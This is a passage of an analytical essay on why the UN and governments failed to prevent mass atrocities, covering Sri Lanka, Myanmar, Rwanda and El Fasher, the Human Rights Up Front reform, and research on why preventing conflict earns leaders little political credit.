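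The Policy Committee, where the heads of the main UN departments met under the secretary-general, discussed the figures on 12 March. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wanted to publish them. According to the passages that TamilNet printed, the resident coordinator and several department heads "did not stand by the casualty numbers" and said the data were not verified. The next day Ban's chief of staff asked the human rights chief for "some dilution of tone and rigour in reference to numbers". She still published them on 14 March, saying more than 2,800 civilians had died and both sides might have committed war crimes. The government then used the other officials' doubts to discredit her.

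Officials gave two main reasons for holding back. They said nobody could verify the figures, but the panel found that they had been checked well, and pointed out that the UN had used evidence of the same quality to publicly accuse the LTTE of killing civilians. Officials also feared that the UN would lose access to people who needed help if it criticized the government. This was a serious concern in the autumn of 2008, when the UN was meeting perhaps a fifth of the Wanni's food needs, but by the spring it was meeting almost none. Officials then argued that they were protecting negotiations for a pause in the fighting and access to the camps for people who had got out of the Wanni. The government strictly limited access to the camps and never granted a pause that would have let the UN move civilians to safety.

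The panel cannot show that publishing the figures earlier would have stopped the shelling. Several officials told it that exact numbers would have changed little, since the UN was already reporting thousands of deaths. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the report's allegations against the government as "unsubstantiated, erroneous and replete with conjecture and bias", so it would hardly have welcomed the figures in 2009. The argument for giving them to the Security Council is much stronger. Some Council members wanted to take up the war and complained that the Secretariat was telling them almost nothing, so they relied on Human Rights Watch and similar groups for information. The Council held no formal meeting on Sri Lanka in the war's final months.

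### Nobody in charge

No part of the UN had the duty, authority and resources needed to own the response. The panel found the work spread across at least six offices:

- Ban's chief of staff was the most senior official on Sri Lanka, but he also had to run the secretary-general's office.
- The humanitarian chief was the most visible and visited five times in three years. He tried to keep his work separate from "political" questions, a label that officials sometimes stretched to include who was killing civilians.
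- The political department wrote strategies but had no authority over UN staff in Sri Lanka.
- OHCHR had the expertise but no direct role in supervising the UN's response or dealing with the Security Council.
- The special adviser on genocide prevention told the government that he would "not speak out".
- The resident coordinator reported through the UN's development agency, which did not think it was its job to guide him on war crimes. In early 2009 he excluded his own human rights adviser from key meetings.

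The Policy Committee discussed Sri Lanka only once in the last nine months of the war. The panel held the government and the LTTE mainly responsible for the killing, but called the UN's own part a "systemic failure".

### Human Rights Up Front

The UN responded with a plan of action, *Rights Up Front* (2013), dated 9 July 2013 and launched publicly that December. Opinio Juris' *Assessing the UN's new "Rights Up Front" Action Plan* (2014) lists six actions, including making staff understand what the UN's human rights duties meant for their own jobs and giving member states "candid information" about people at risk. Kurtz's *Courage and Coherence* (2015) counts more than 60 measures.

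The United Nations' *Human Rights up Front* (2015), an overview for staff, sets out how the system was meant to work at three levels:

1. In every country, the senior UN official has staff assess the risk of serious abuses, raises concerns with the authorities and adjusts the UN's programmes.
2. Every three months, officials at headquarters scan each region for early signs of trouble and discuss the countries that are getting worse. This is the Regional Quarterly Review.
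3. In the most urgent cases, the deputy secretary-general calls the heads of UN bodies together as a Senior Action Group, which agrees on one analysis and one strategy.

Under the plan, aid and development workers were also to treat protecting civilians as part of their job, whichever agency employed them. Jan Eliasson, then deputy secretary-general, promised staff who "stick their necks out" that "we will back them up fully". From 2015, senior officials' annual appraisals were to cover their record in carrying out the plan.

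Some of this would have helped in 2009. The staff who came back from the convoy would have had somewhere to take their evidence, and the resident coordinator could not have thought that the killing of civilians lay outside his job. The Senior Action Group is a less convincing remedy, because it ensures that senior officials decide but they can still decide to keep quiet. The Policy Committee had also brought the heads of departments together, and in March 2009 most of its members opposed fuller reporting.

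Human Rights Up Front also gave nobody new powers. Petrie's panel had wanted one senior official to have overall responsibility for each crisis, but the initiative relied mostly on existing officials co-ordinating better. It could not make a government admit monitors or oblige the Security Council to discuss a country. Strauss (2018), in *The UN Secretary-General's Human Rights Up Front Initiative*, found that officials kept much of the initiative confidential because they feared how member states would react, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether anyone was carrying it out.

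### Myanmar in 2017

Myanmar had long denied citizenship to most of the Rohingya, who lived mainly in Rakhine state in the west. In October 2016 Rohingya militants attacked police posts there, and the army's reprisals drove tens of thousands of people into Bangladesh. The militants attacked again on 25 August 2017, and soldiers responded by burning villages, killing and raping civilians, and forcing more than 700,000 people over the border within months. A UN fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

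Ban's successor, António Guterres, asked Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, to review the UN's work in Myanmar from 2010 to 2018. Rosenthal concluded that "systemic and structural failures" had prevented a unified strategy, and that the UN had been "relatively impotent" to work with the authorities to reverse the decline in human rights (UN News, 2019).

The officials he described had split into two camps over whether to criticize the government publicly. Myanmar's generals had been giving up some of their power since 2011, and the party of Aung San Suu Kyi, long the country's leading dissident, won the 2015 election. Supporters of quiet diplomacy, including the resident coordinator, wanted to help this transition along and feared that public criticism would damage it and end the UN's access to Rakhine. Human rights officials thought silence made it easier for the abuses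 to continue. Both camps had a reasonable case, and a single strategy could have combined private talks with public criticism. But nobody in New York settled the argument, so the two camps carried on separately and the government could deal with whichever officials it found easier.

Rosenthal treated the failure as collective and did not blame particular officials. Nineteen non-governmental organisations had asked in March 2019 for an inquiry that would ensure accountability as well as draw lessons, according to a later letter from 16 groups published by Human Rights Watch (2019). His approach has some merit, because blaming a resident coordinator can excuse the superiors who left the dispute unresolved. But Human Rights Up Front had promised to judge senior officials on their own records, and a finding of shared responsibility gave the UN no reason to keep that promise.

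### The two reviews compared

| Subject | Sri Lanka (Petrie, 2012) | Myanmar (Rosenthal, 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Most senior officials muted criticism of the government to protect access | Officials split between quiet diplomacy and public criticism |
| Strategy | No comprehensive plan and no clear leader at headquarters | No common strategy, even at the top |
| Staff in the country | Development specialists with too little experience of war and human rights law | A divided team that worked badly together |
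| Information | Good casualty data, most of which senior officials held back | Poor gathering and sharing of information from the field |
| Member states | No formal meeting until the war was over | Too little support from the Security Council |
| Individual responsibility | Identifies officials by post, but finds a systemic failure | Finds a collective failure and blames no individual |

The two reviews' findings on strategy and member states are almost the same, and they differ most clearly on public criticism. Over Sri Lanka in 2009, most senior officials agreed to say little and the human rights chief was nearly alone in objecting. Over Myanmar, the two sides were more evenly matched. Human Rights Up Front may have encouraged more people to argue, but it did not provide a way to settle their disagreements.

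### Why the reform did not prevent the second failure

Myanmar was a fair test of Human Rights Up Front, because the reform was aimed mainly at countries with a development team and no peacekeeping mission. One explanation for its failure there is that the UN never properly carried it out. *Policy or aspiration*, a 2019 study by Damplo and Saad based on nearly a year of research, found that the Secretariat had shared so little clear information that many people inside and outside the UN thought the initiative was dead or "reconfigured beyond recognition". Its main sponsors, Ban and Eliasson, had left office at the end of 2016, eight months before the expulsion. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, is more favourable and says the initiative continued under Guterres in updated form.

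The other explanation is that member states would not have acted however well the UN was organised. Petrie's panel called the difficulty states have in agreeing "the single most significant factor" limiting what the UN can do about such crises. IPS's *'Rights Up Front'* (2013) reported that Eliasson, at the launch in 2013, named the lack of broad and timely political support as a main obstacle. Kurtz argues that states that want a bolder UN have to support it when it speaks out.

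The events of September 2017 support this second view. Guterres wrote to the Security Council about Rakhine on 2 September, and nine days later the UN human rights chief publicly called the army's campaign "a textbook example of ethnic cleansing". This was much blunter than anything Ban had said about Sri Lanka's army. Yet the Council, where China protected Myanmar, agreed on nothing stronger than a formal statement in November, when most of the Rohingya had already fled. In February 2017, before the expulsion, the human rights chief's office had also publicly reported that the army had very likely committed crimes against humanity in its earlier reprisals. But other UN officials still favoured quiet diplomacy, so nobody knows what united pressure might have achieved in the ten months after the first attacks.

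UN officials did not need a vote by member states to agree on a strategy, so the states' reluctance cannot explain why they had none. Poor implementation therefore explains the UN's behavior better than that reluctance does, though the reluctance probably explains more of what happened to the Rohingya. Each problem also makes the other worse. Petrie's panel found that UN headquarters had told states what it thought they wanted to hear, the same self-censorship that shaped the plans for UNAMIR. States that are told little have less reason to act.

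The panel also gave an example of the two working together. In 2005 the UN sent an initial team of about 15 international staff to Nepal, then in a civil war. An informal coalition of Security Council members and neighbouring states backed the team, and within about a year it had helped bring about a ceasefire and end attacks on thousands of civilians. Sri Lanka's government might not have accepted such a team, as Nepal's did.

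### What remained by 2026

Parts of Human Rights Up Front outlasted the name. Under Guterres, the quarterly regional reviews became monthly, and in 2020 he issued a broader Call to Action for Human Rights. It is unclear whether anything still operated under the original name in 2025 or 2026.

The UN had less money by then. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Cut to the quick* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, 9 per cent less than the year before, with 21 per cent fewer posts. In late January Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" because states were not paying what they owed. The UN's political department (DPPA) also depends on voluntary donations. Its *MYA Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that a shortfall in donations forced the department to cut its activities by 30 per cent overall, though the department says it kept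 up support in critical situations.

Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping missions under strain as funding cuts and new threats grow* (2026) quotes Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peace operations, as saying that closed bases and fewer flights have weakened early warning by peacekeeping missions, "creating blind spots". These cuts matter less for countries like Sri Lanka and Myanmar, which had no such missions. In those countries, the UN relies on a few political and human rights advisers attached to its development staff.

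None of these figures measures the effect on Human Rights Up Front. Its meetings cost little, and other parts of the UN can still take up a warning, as the Human Rights Council did over El Obeid in 2026. But the monthly review in New York depends on reports from the field, so officials will have less to review if the UN cuts advisers' posts.

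## Why preventing a conflict earns little political credit

A government that cuts political and human rights advisers saves money at once, and if a war follows years later, few people will trace it to the cut. Leaders who receive a warning face the same imbalance. If they act, the spending, diplomatic quarrels and any casualties are visible immediately, but a massacre they prevent is not. If the country stays peaceful, critics can say it was never in danger.

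Critics who say that a mass killing would not have happened even without the intervention will often be right, since even the countries at highest risk usually do not have one. Peace after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that it worked.

### Rose's prevention paradox

This problem is easy to confuse with the "prevention paradox" that the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in public health. Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk. A measure aimed at everyone may therefore prevent much illness yet offer "little to each participating individual", as quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*.

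Suppose a million people change their diet and 1,000 of them avoid a heart attack as a result. Each person had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of benefiting, so few have much reason to make the change. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose listed poor motivation among the drawbacks of such measures.

Health officials can count heart attacks across the whole population and see the number fall. In conflict prevention, people spared a conflict gain enormously, but nobody can tell whether it would have happened. When a government spends a little on each of 30 countries at risk, most of those countries would have stayed peaceful without the money, just as most people who receive preventive treatment would not have had a heart attack without it.

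### A simple model

A leader who cares only about the political consequences will act on a warning when

p × e × (B + v) > C

- **p** is the chance of an atrocity if the leader does nothing.
- **e** is the fraction of that risk that action would remove.
- **B** is the blame the leader avoids if the atrocity does not happen.
- **v** is the credit the leader gets for preventing it.
- **C** is the political cost of acting.

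B, v and C must be in the same unit, such as points of public approval. In the earlier example, an informant's report raises the estimated chance of a mass killing to 26 per cent. Suppose that acting would halve the risk but lower the leader's approval by 1 point, and that the blame and the credit are worth 5 points each. The left side is then 0.26 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.3, which is greater than 1, so the leader acts. If v is zero, the left side falls to 0.65 and the leader does nothing.

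Losing the credit also delays action. This leader acts once p passes 20 per cent with full credit, but only once it passes 40 per cent without it. By the time the evidence is that strong, the militias may be better armed and action may remove only a quarter of the risk, which would raise the threshold to 80 per cent.

B may also be small for a distant country. If B is 1 point and v is zero, the leader will not act even when certain that the atrocity is coming and that action would prevent it.

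These numbers are invented, and the model optimistically assumes that people give credit only when a leader has averted an atrocity. Nobody can identify those cases, so the public has to either reward every effort that is followed by peace, including useless ones, or reward none.

Even fully rational voters may not reward prevention. In the formal model in Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), voters cannot see politicians' motives for spending on disaster prevention. They know that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, but still re-elect them at very high rates.

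### Evidence from American disaster spending

The best-known test of whether voters reward prevention concerns natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. For each county, they added up federal disaster spending in the three years before the election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and training for firefighters.

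They then tested whether the president's party did better where spending had risen. Their regressions compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national swings, disaster damage, and the party's previous vote.

Healy and Malhotra found that raising US disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, or one extra vote for roughly $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although they estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

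Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit probably does not explain this. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and hardly any preparedness money did. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they could not test whether voters had never heard of the preparedness spending.

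In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) think this is a likely explanation. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. The researchers also described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

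The two studies are compatible, because Gilens and his co-authors told people about the spending, whereas voters in real elections had to find out for themselves. People's opinions of an imaginary governor are weaker evidence than election results, but voters also approved 9 of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that the researchers found. This suggests that people would value prevention if they noticed it, and that v is near zero mainly because few do.

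A further hint comes from Project Impact, a federal programme that in the late 1990s gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 points better between 1996 and 2000 in the counties involved than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck Washington State, where the programme reportedly helped to limit the damage.

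These findings apply only partly to foreign conflicts. People saved from a massacre abroad can't vote for the president, as people protected by a flood defence can, so the president probably gets less credit for preventing a massacre and less blame for failing to. Voters also receive no relief cheques after a foreign war, so the study gives no reason to think that leaders win votes by responding late. Many of the people who handle warnings, such as ambassadors and UN officials, never face an election. Their credit comes from superiors, who are no better placed than voters to see that a conflict was prevented.

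Research on disasters also suggests that leaders can escape some of the blame. Gasper and Reeves (2011) examined elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage but responded far more strongly to what officials did about it. If people judge atrocities the same way, a leader who failed to prevent one can limit the harm to their reputation with a vigorous relief operation.

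### Estimates of what prevention saves

Economists have tried to make the invisible benefit visible by putting a price on it. In *Pathways for Peace*, a joint study published in 2018, the UN and the World Bank estimated that a larger system of prevention would save between $5 billion and $70 billion a year. The calculations came from Mueller (2017), in *How Much Is Prevention Worth?*

Nobody can observe a world with more prevention, so Mueller simulated one in four steps:

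1. He sorted each country's history from 1975 to 2014 into seven states, including stable peace, high risk, civil war and recovery, and counted how often countries moved between them. A high-risk country had about an 11 per cent chance of entering armed conflict or civil war within a year.
2. He put a price on conflict, based on lost economic growth and on deaths in battle, which he valued at $577,000 each.
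3. He assumed that prevention would lower the chance of a high-risk country entering conflict.
4. He projected the world 15 years ahead with and without prevention. The difference in losses and in later aid and peacekeeping costs, minus the cost of prevention, was the saving.

The table shows his three sets of assumptions and the results.

| | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
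| Reduction in the risk of conflict | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Cost per country per year | $1 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| Growth lost in each year of civil war | 2.5 points | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Net saving per year | $4.8 billion | $33.3 billion | About $70 billion |

The first row is an assumption. Mueller writes that he had "no way to causally infer the impact of prevention" on conflict. His results therefore show what prevention would be worth if it worked half the time, but they are not evidence that it does.

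The International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence and up to $103 in high-risk countries with some recent violence. Where violence is already severe, the estimated return is $27. These returns are higher than in earlier work, partly because the paper's more detailed model accounts more fully for how one war tends to lead to another.

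The headline figures are based on an assumed success rate of only 5 per cent. If returns fell in proportion to the success rate, prevention would break even at about 0.2 per cent, even on the $26 figure.

The estimates are more open to challenge in how they count economic damage. When Mueller and his co-authors leave out the effect of conflict on growth, the returns fall sharply, and under their pessimistic assumptions prevention pays in only four of the model's twelve stages of risk. They also accept that weak growth may help to cause wars. If it does, preventing a war will not restore all the growth that the model counts as lost.

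### Why the estimates have not moved budgets

A finance minister in a donor country has good reason to be wary of a promised return of $26 or more per dollar, because most of it goes to other countries. In Mueller's neutral scenario, donors spend about $2.1 billion a year on prevention and save $1.2 billion on later aid and peacekeeping, or 57 cents per dollar spent. The countries at risk avoid losses of about $34 billion a year. That makes prevention an excellent use of foreign aid, but donors do not recover their spending within the simulation's 15 years.

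Prevention costs most in the first year, and donors' yearly savings only come close to their yearly costs after about 15 years, when few of the ministers who approved the spending will still be in office. The savings may also appear in a different budget, for example if a foreign ministry pays for mediators and the defence ministry avoids a deployment.

A prevention programme would not look impressive even if it worked. Suppose donors intervene in 100 high-risk countries for a year and halve the risk of conflict in each. Without help, about 11 of the countries would have entered conflict. With help, five or six still do, and a minister can name them. But the minister cannot identify the five or six that avoided conflict because of the programme, since they look the same as the 89 or so that would have stayed peaceful anyway.

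Estimates of the savings from prevention vary widely, which makes political credit harder to earn. The Igarapé Institute's *Forecasting Dividends of Conflict Prevention 2020-2030* (2020) estimates savings of $3.1 trillion to $9.8 trillion over a decade if prevention becomes 25 to 75 per cent more effective. Per year, this is more than ten times the range in *Pathways for Peace*. Advocates, including Monnier and colleagues, also quote the IMF paper's returns without the assumptions behind them.

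Meanwhile, existing emergencies have visible victims. According to Monnier and colleagues, humanitarian agencies were $32 billion short of what they needed in 2025, so a government that moved money into prevention might have to take it from people who were already hungry. Even before aid was cut, Mueller found that donors gave high-risk countries hardly more aid than stable ones and increased it only after violence had begun.

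### Conviction and evaluation

Leaders sometimes act without expecting credit, because they think it is right. Votes alone are unlikely to explain why governments sent UN peacekeepers to Macedonia in the 1990s, before any war had started there. An extra term inside the model's brackets can represent the value a leader personally places on preventing the atrocity. In the informant example, a value of 5 points would fully replace the missing credit.

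But officials who act out of conviction do not always favour prevention. The diplomats who kept Darfur off the Security Council's agenda wanted to end a larger war, and the UN officials whom Barnett describes believed they had a duty to protect peacekeeping. When officials do support prevention out of conviction, that support lasts only while they are in office.

Careful evaluation is a more durable source of credit. Researchers can compare places that received help with similar places that did not. Mueller and colleagues did this for IMF lending programmes. After adjusting for the fact that these programmes tend to go to riskier countries, they estimated that the programmes reduce the likelihood of violence by 1.5 to 4 percentage points. One of the researchers works for the IMF, but the method is sound in principle.

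Preventive diplomacy is harder to evaluate because there are few cases. A researcher would need roughly 380 high-risk cases with an intervention and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in yearly risk from 11 to 5.5 per cent. Mueller's neutral scenario involves about five interventions a year, so collecting enough cases would take some 75 years.

Evaluators will learn more from local programmes, such as mediation of land disputes in hundreds of villages. They can also check intermediate results, such as whether a militia disarmed or a government let aid agencies in. This evidence is more likely to help an official defend a budget than to make a president popular. Announcing a success may also undo it, because a government that has quietly backed down will not want outsiders to say so.

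If leaders can't expect credit, reformers can try to increase the blame for inaction, because B and v count equally in the model. In the informant example, raising B from 5 points to 10 has the same effect as restoring full credit. A written record of who received a warning and what they decided would make inaction easier to trace if a parliamentary committee or journalist later asked to see it.

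## Whether lack of political will explains inaction

Leaders who get little credit for preventing a massacre have good reason to avoid the expense and risk of trying. Critics usually call their inaction a lack of political will. Whether that phrase explains the inaction depends on what the critic means by it.

"Lack of political will" is often only a label for the fact that nobody acted. When critics say that governments ignored a massacre because they lacked the will, and cite the inaction itself as proof, the explanation is circular and no evidence could count against it.

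"Lack of political will" can also mean that leaders cared less about the victims than about something else, such as the safety of their own soldiers. Or it can mean that leaders might have liked to help but expected voters, legislators or allies to punish them for it. The remedy depends on which is meant. A different leader might have acted on the same warning if the problem was the leader's preferences. But if the problem was incentives, most leaders in that office would have done the same, and reformers have to change the penalties and rewards that leaders face.

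Either claim needs evidence beyond the inaction itself, such as a record of the options that leaders turned down and their reasons. As an explanation of a particular failure, it rests on three premises:

1. Leaders knew about the danger.
2. An effective action was available to them.
3. They declined it because of what it would cost them.

Inaction can have causes other than a lack of political will. Leaders may not have known about the threat, in which case the fault lay in the warning or in how officials passed it on. It may also be that nothing would have worked, even if leaders had been willing to act. Leaders may also reject an action within their means for another reason, such as sincerely believing it would do harm.

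### Somalia and the American directive on peacekeeping

*Bystanders to Genocide* (Power 2001) makes the best-known case that the United States lacked the political will to intervene in Rwanda. Power interviewed dozens of American officials over three years and read hundreds of pages of declassified documents. She concludes that staying out of Rwanda was an explicit aim of American policy.

Much of her explanation starts with Somalia. On 5 October 1993, two days after the battle in Mogadishu that killed 18 Americans, the United States reluctantly voted to set up UNAMIR but made clear that it would not consider sending its own troops. Congress already owed the UN half a billion dollars in dues and peacekeeping costs. Pentagon leaders concluded from Somalia that neither Congress nor the White House would stand by a peacekeeping mission in Africa once it ran into trouble.

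Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of peacekeeping policy, was meanwhile managing work on a presidential directive, PDD-25. The administration published it on 3 May 1994, four weeks into the genocide. It listed sixteen factors for officials to consider. Seven applied to any US vote on a UN operation, six more if Americans took part, and the last three if Americans were likely to fight.

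The directive required officials to ask, among other things, whether American interests were at stake, whether Congress approved, whether a ceasefire was working and how the mission would end. For Rwanda in May 1994, most of the answers weighed against a mission. Some of the questions applied even to missions without Americans, so the directive also gave officials grounds for obstructing other countries' efforts. Clarke defends it as an attempt to save peacekeeping, which by then had almost no support in Washington.

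### The decisions of April and May 1994

Around 14 April, a week after Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium's foreign minister, Willy Claes, telephoned the State Department to ask for "cover". Belgium was pulling out and did not want to be seen leaving alone. Secretary of State Christopher agreed to support a full UN withdrawal and wrote in a cable on 15 April that there was "insufficient justification" for keeping any peacekeepers in Rwanda. When Albright and some African governments objected, the United States pressed instead for a deep cut in the force, which the Security Council approved on 21 April.

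The force could still protect people without the Belgians, contrary to Clarke's recollection that it was "a rump mission incapable of doing anything to help people". Dallaire was supposed to keep only 270 troops but kept 503. About 25,000 Rwandans eventually gathered at places that peacekeepers guarded, and the killers were generally reluctant to massacre large groups in front of foreigners. At the Hôtel des Mille Collines in Kigali, ten peacekeepers and four UN observers helped to protect several hundred people until the genocide ended.

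American officials also turned down or delayed cheaper measures. Dallaire and some State Department officials wanted to silence Radio Mille Collines, which was broadcasting the names and addresses of people to kill. Frank Wisner of the Pentagon replied on 5 May that jamming would be ineffective and expensive, at about $8,500 an hour to fly the only suitable aircraft. On 19 May the UN asked for fifty armoured personnel carriers for its new force. Officials argued over whether the vehicles should have wheels or tracks and who would pay to ship them. The United States began moving them a month later, without the radios and heavy machine guns they needed, and the genocide was over before they arrived.

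These refusals are much better evidence of unwillingness than inaction alone, because officials wrote down the burdens they objected to, and some of those burdens were tiny. It is harder to say what Clinton himself was unwilling to do, because he could not have refused options he never considered. According to Power, he never called his senior advisers together to discuss the killings, and nobody in the government debated sending American troops. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, never saw the cable of 15 April.

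Power argues that Clinton could have found out what was happening if he had wanted to. Not asking was also politically safe, because the leading newspapers' editorials discouraged intervention and members of Congress heard little about Rwanda from their constituents. She points out that leaders cite the lack of public support for action while doing nothing to create any, so they are partly responsible for the political incentives they face.

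"Lack of will" poorly describes why other officials declined to act. Like the UN staff whom Barnett studied, many Americans who believed in humanitarian intervention feared that a second failure after Somalia would end peacekeeping. They were trying to protect future victims rather than their own careers. They made an error of judgement, and stronger resolve might only have made them defend the withdrawal more firmly.

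### Kuperman's case that intervention would have come too late

In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, Alan Kuperman disputes the other two premises, that leaders knew about the genocide and that they could have stopped it. He argues that even if leaders had sent Western troops as soon as they learned the genocide was nationwide, the troops could have saved at most about a quarter of the roughly 500,000 Tutsi who died.

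Kuperman thinks Clinton could not have known of the genocide before about 20 April, when roughly half of the victims were already dead. He estimates that the United States would have needed about 15,000 troops with 26,550 tons of equipment to stop the killing throughout the country. Rwanda has no coast, so everything would have had to come by air. At an optimistic 800 tons a day, the airlift would have taken 33 days, or about 40 with preparation and travel. The first units could have taken control of Kigali within about two weeks, but troops would have had to wait for helicopters and vehicles before moving into the rest of the country.

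He also considered two smaller operations.

| Operation, ordered about 20 April | Force | When large-scale killing would have stopped | Tutsi saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 15,000 troops | 15–25 May | 125,000 |
| South and west only, away from the war with the RPF | 6,000 troops | By 11 May, in that area | 100,000 |
| Air power alone | Aircraft based in neighbouring countries | No date given | 75,000 |

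The smaller ground force does almost as well because it could have avoided the fighting and gone straight to the area where most Tutsi lived. The figure for air power is much less reliable, because Kuperman only supposes that air power might have prevented half of the 150,000 deaths still to come.

Alison Des Forges, a historian of Rwanda who worked with Human Rights Watch, rejected his dates and numbers. Her *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000) cites a State Department briefing of 8 April as evidence that American officials knew, two days into the killing, that soldiers were murdering Tutsi and that the violence had spread beyond the capital. She argues that UN peacekeepers and the roughly 1,000 French and Belgian troops who flew in to evacuate foreigners could have deterred the killers.

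Kuperman replied that Des Forges had not mentioned genocide in her own article of 17 April, and that Hutu forces in Kigali outnumbered the lightly armed evacuation troops by five to one. His first point fairly shows how confusing the events were. But by 8 April officials knew enough to see that removing the peacekeepers would expose the people sheltering with them, even without knowing that the genocide was nationwide.

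The larger weakness in Kuperman's calculation is that he treats the pace of the killing as fixed until troops arrive. Human Rights Watch found that Colonel Bagosora and his allies used the first two weeks of foreign inaction to argue that the genocide could succeed, to silence dissenters and to recruit more killers. If so, an early show of force could have saved people in places that no foreign soldier reached. Kuperman thinks news of an intervention would instead have made the killers hurry, as they did when the RPF approached. Nobody can settle this now, so his figure of 125,000 cannot be treated as a maximum or a minimum.

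An earlier order would have helped, but less than many people assume. Dallaire asked for 5,000 more troops on 10 April. Kuperman estimates that they could not have begun major operations much before 20 April, even if governments had agreed at once. If the troops had stopped all killing from then on, and the earlier killing had been unchanged, they would have saved about 250,000 people, but about 250,000 others would still have died.

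Power calls Kuperman's claims about what force could have achieved speculative. She adds that saving even 75,000 people would have been "no small achievement", which Kuperman does not dispute. In his reply to Des Forges, he also accepts that a lack of will led the United States and Britain to block a stronger peacekeeping force before the genocide. He thinks about 3,500 additional well-equipped troops with authority to seize weapons would have had a good chance of averting it.

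### Which opportunities governments missed

George and Holl argue that a critic who says an opportunity was missed is making a claim about an alternative history and has to support it. The action must have been available at the time, and the critic should say whether it would have improved the outcome or only might have. The options in Rwanda differ a good deal in how available they were and how likely they were to help.

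| Option | Was it available? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen UNAMIR in early 1994 | Yes. Belgium asked for it, though governments would still have had to find the troops | Might have prevented the genocide |
| Keep the evacuation troops in Kigali from 9 April | Partly. They were few, and the RPF threatened to attack them if they stayed | Might have limited the killing in the capital |
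| Keep the remaining 2,100 peacekeepers after 21 April | Yes, if their governments agreed | Would probably have protected more people at guarded sites |
| Jam Radio Mille Collines | Yes, though Wisner said it would take weeks to arrange | Might have slowed the killing, but the organisers also had the army's own radio network |
| Send an American division after 20 April | Physically yes, but Congress would have resisted | Would probably have saved many thousands, but not most of the victims |

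For Rwanda, then, the premise that an effective action was available is false if "effective" means preventing most of the deaths once the killing had begun, but true if it means saving some tens of thousands of people. Unwillingness to pay explains the refusal to strengthen UNAMIR early in 1994 and the delays over equipment in May well. It only partly explains the decision to cut the force on 21 April, because Clarke and others also misjudged what a small force could do.

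### Warnings as attempts to persuade

In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto develop the objection that critics blame a lack of political will too readily. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade someone, and argue that a few factors shape whether it succeeds, including the type of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the warner and the recipient.

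They compare three governments (the United States, Britain and Germany) and three organisations (the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe). The conflicts they cover are Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They also examine warnings by diplomats and intelligence analysts together with those by journalists and NGO staff, whereas earlier writers had usually studied the two sets separately.

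Comparing several recipients of warnings about the same conflict is a strong design because they are all warned of the same danger. If one government believes a warning and another does not, the difference must come from the messages, the people or the politics. But violence broke out in all four places, so the comparison is little help in estimating how often equally persuasive warnings turn out to be wrong, which a minister deciding whom to trust would want to know.

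Meyer and Otto advise outside warners to identify the officials who matter, build relationships with them and fit the content and timing of each message to them, because credibility matters most when officials have little time to check a claim. They say an organisation that lacks the expertise to recommend a credible response should concentrate on accurate reporting, since bad advice will damage its reputation. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer adds that better warnings would make it easier to hold leaders to account for rejecting them.

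This account improves on the claim that leaders "knew", because an official can read a report without believing it. But it too can become circular if the only evidence that a warning was unpersuasive is that nobody acted on it. A fair test requires a case in which the warner followed most of Meyer and Otto's recommendations.

### El Fasher, 2023–25

The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University combines satellite images with public sources to detect threats to civilians. It documented the Rapid Support Forces' killing of Masalit people in West Darfur in 2023. In *Written Testimony* to a British parliamentary committee, Raymond (2026), who runs the lab, describes what it did next.

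By July 2023 Raymond's team had concluded that the RSF would probably attack El Fasher and the displacement camps around it, where as many as 1.5 million people had sought safety. He told members of the Security Council this in a private briefing that month. When British diplomats asked him what could prevent a massacre, he proposed moving a rapid-reaction brigade from the UN mission in South Sudan, under a new mandate from the Council, within the four months before the roads dried out. He listed what the brigade would need, including aircraft and field hospitals, and admitted that the Council would probably refuse. In later briefings he also suggested an exclusion zone patrolled from the air.

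In November 2023 the lab prematurely judged that an assault was imminent. The RSF began burning the farming villages that fed El Fasher in the spring of 2024, then besieged the city for eighteen months. During the siege the lab published nearly 70 reports. From July 2023 Raymond and his colleagues also gave more than two dozen private briefings to British officials, including senior staff of David Lammy, then foreign secretary. UN officials repeatedly issued warnings too.

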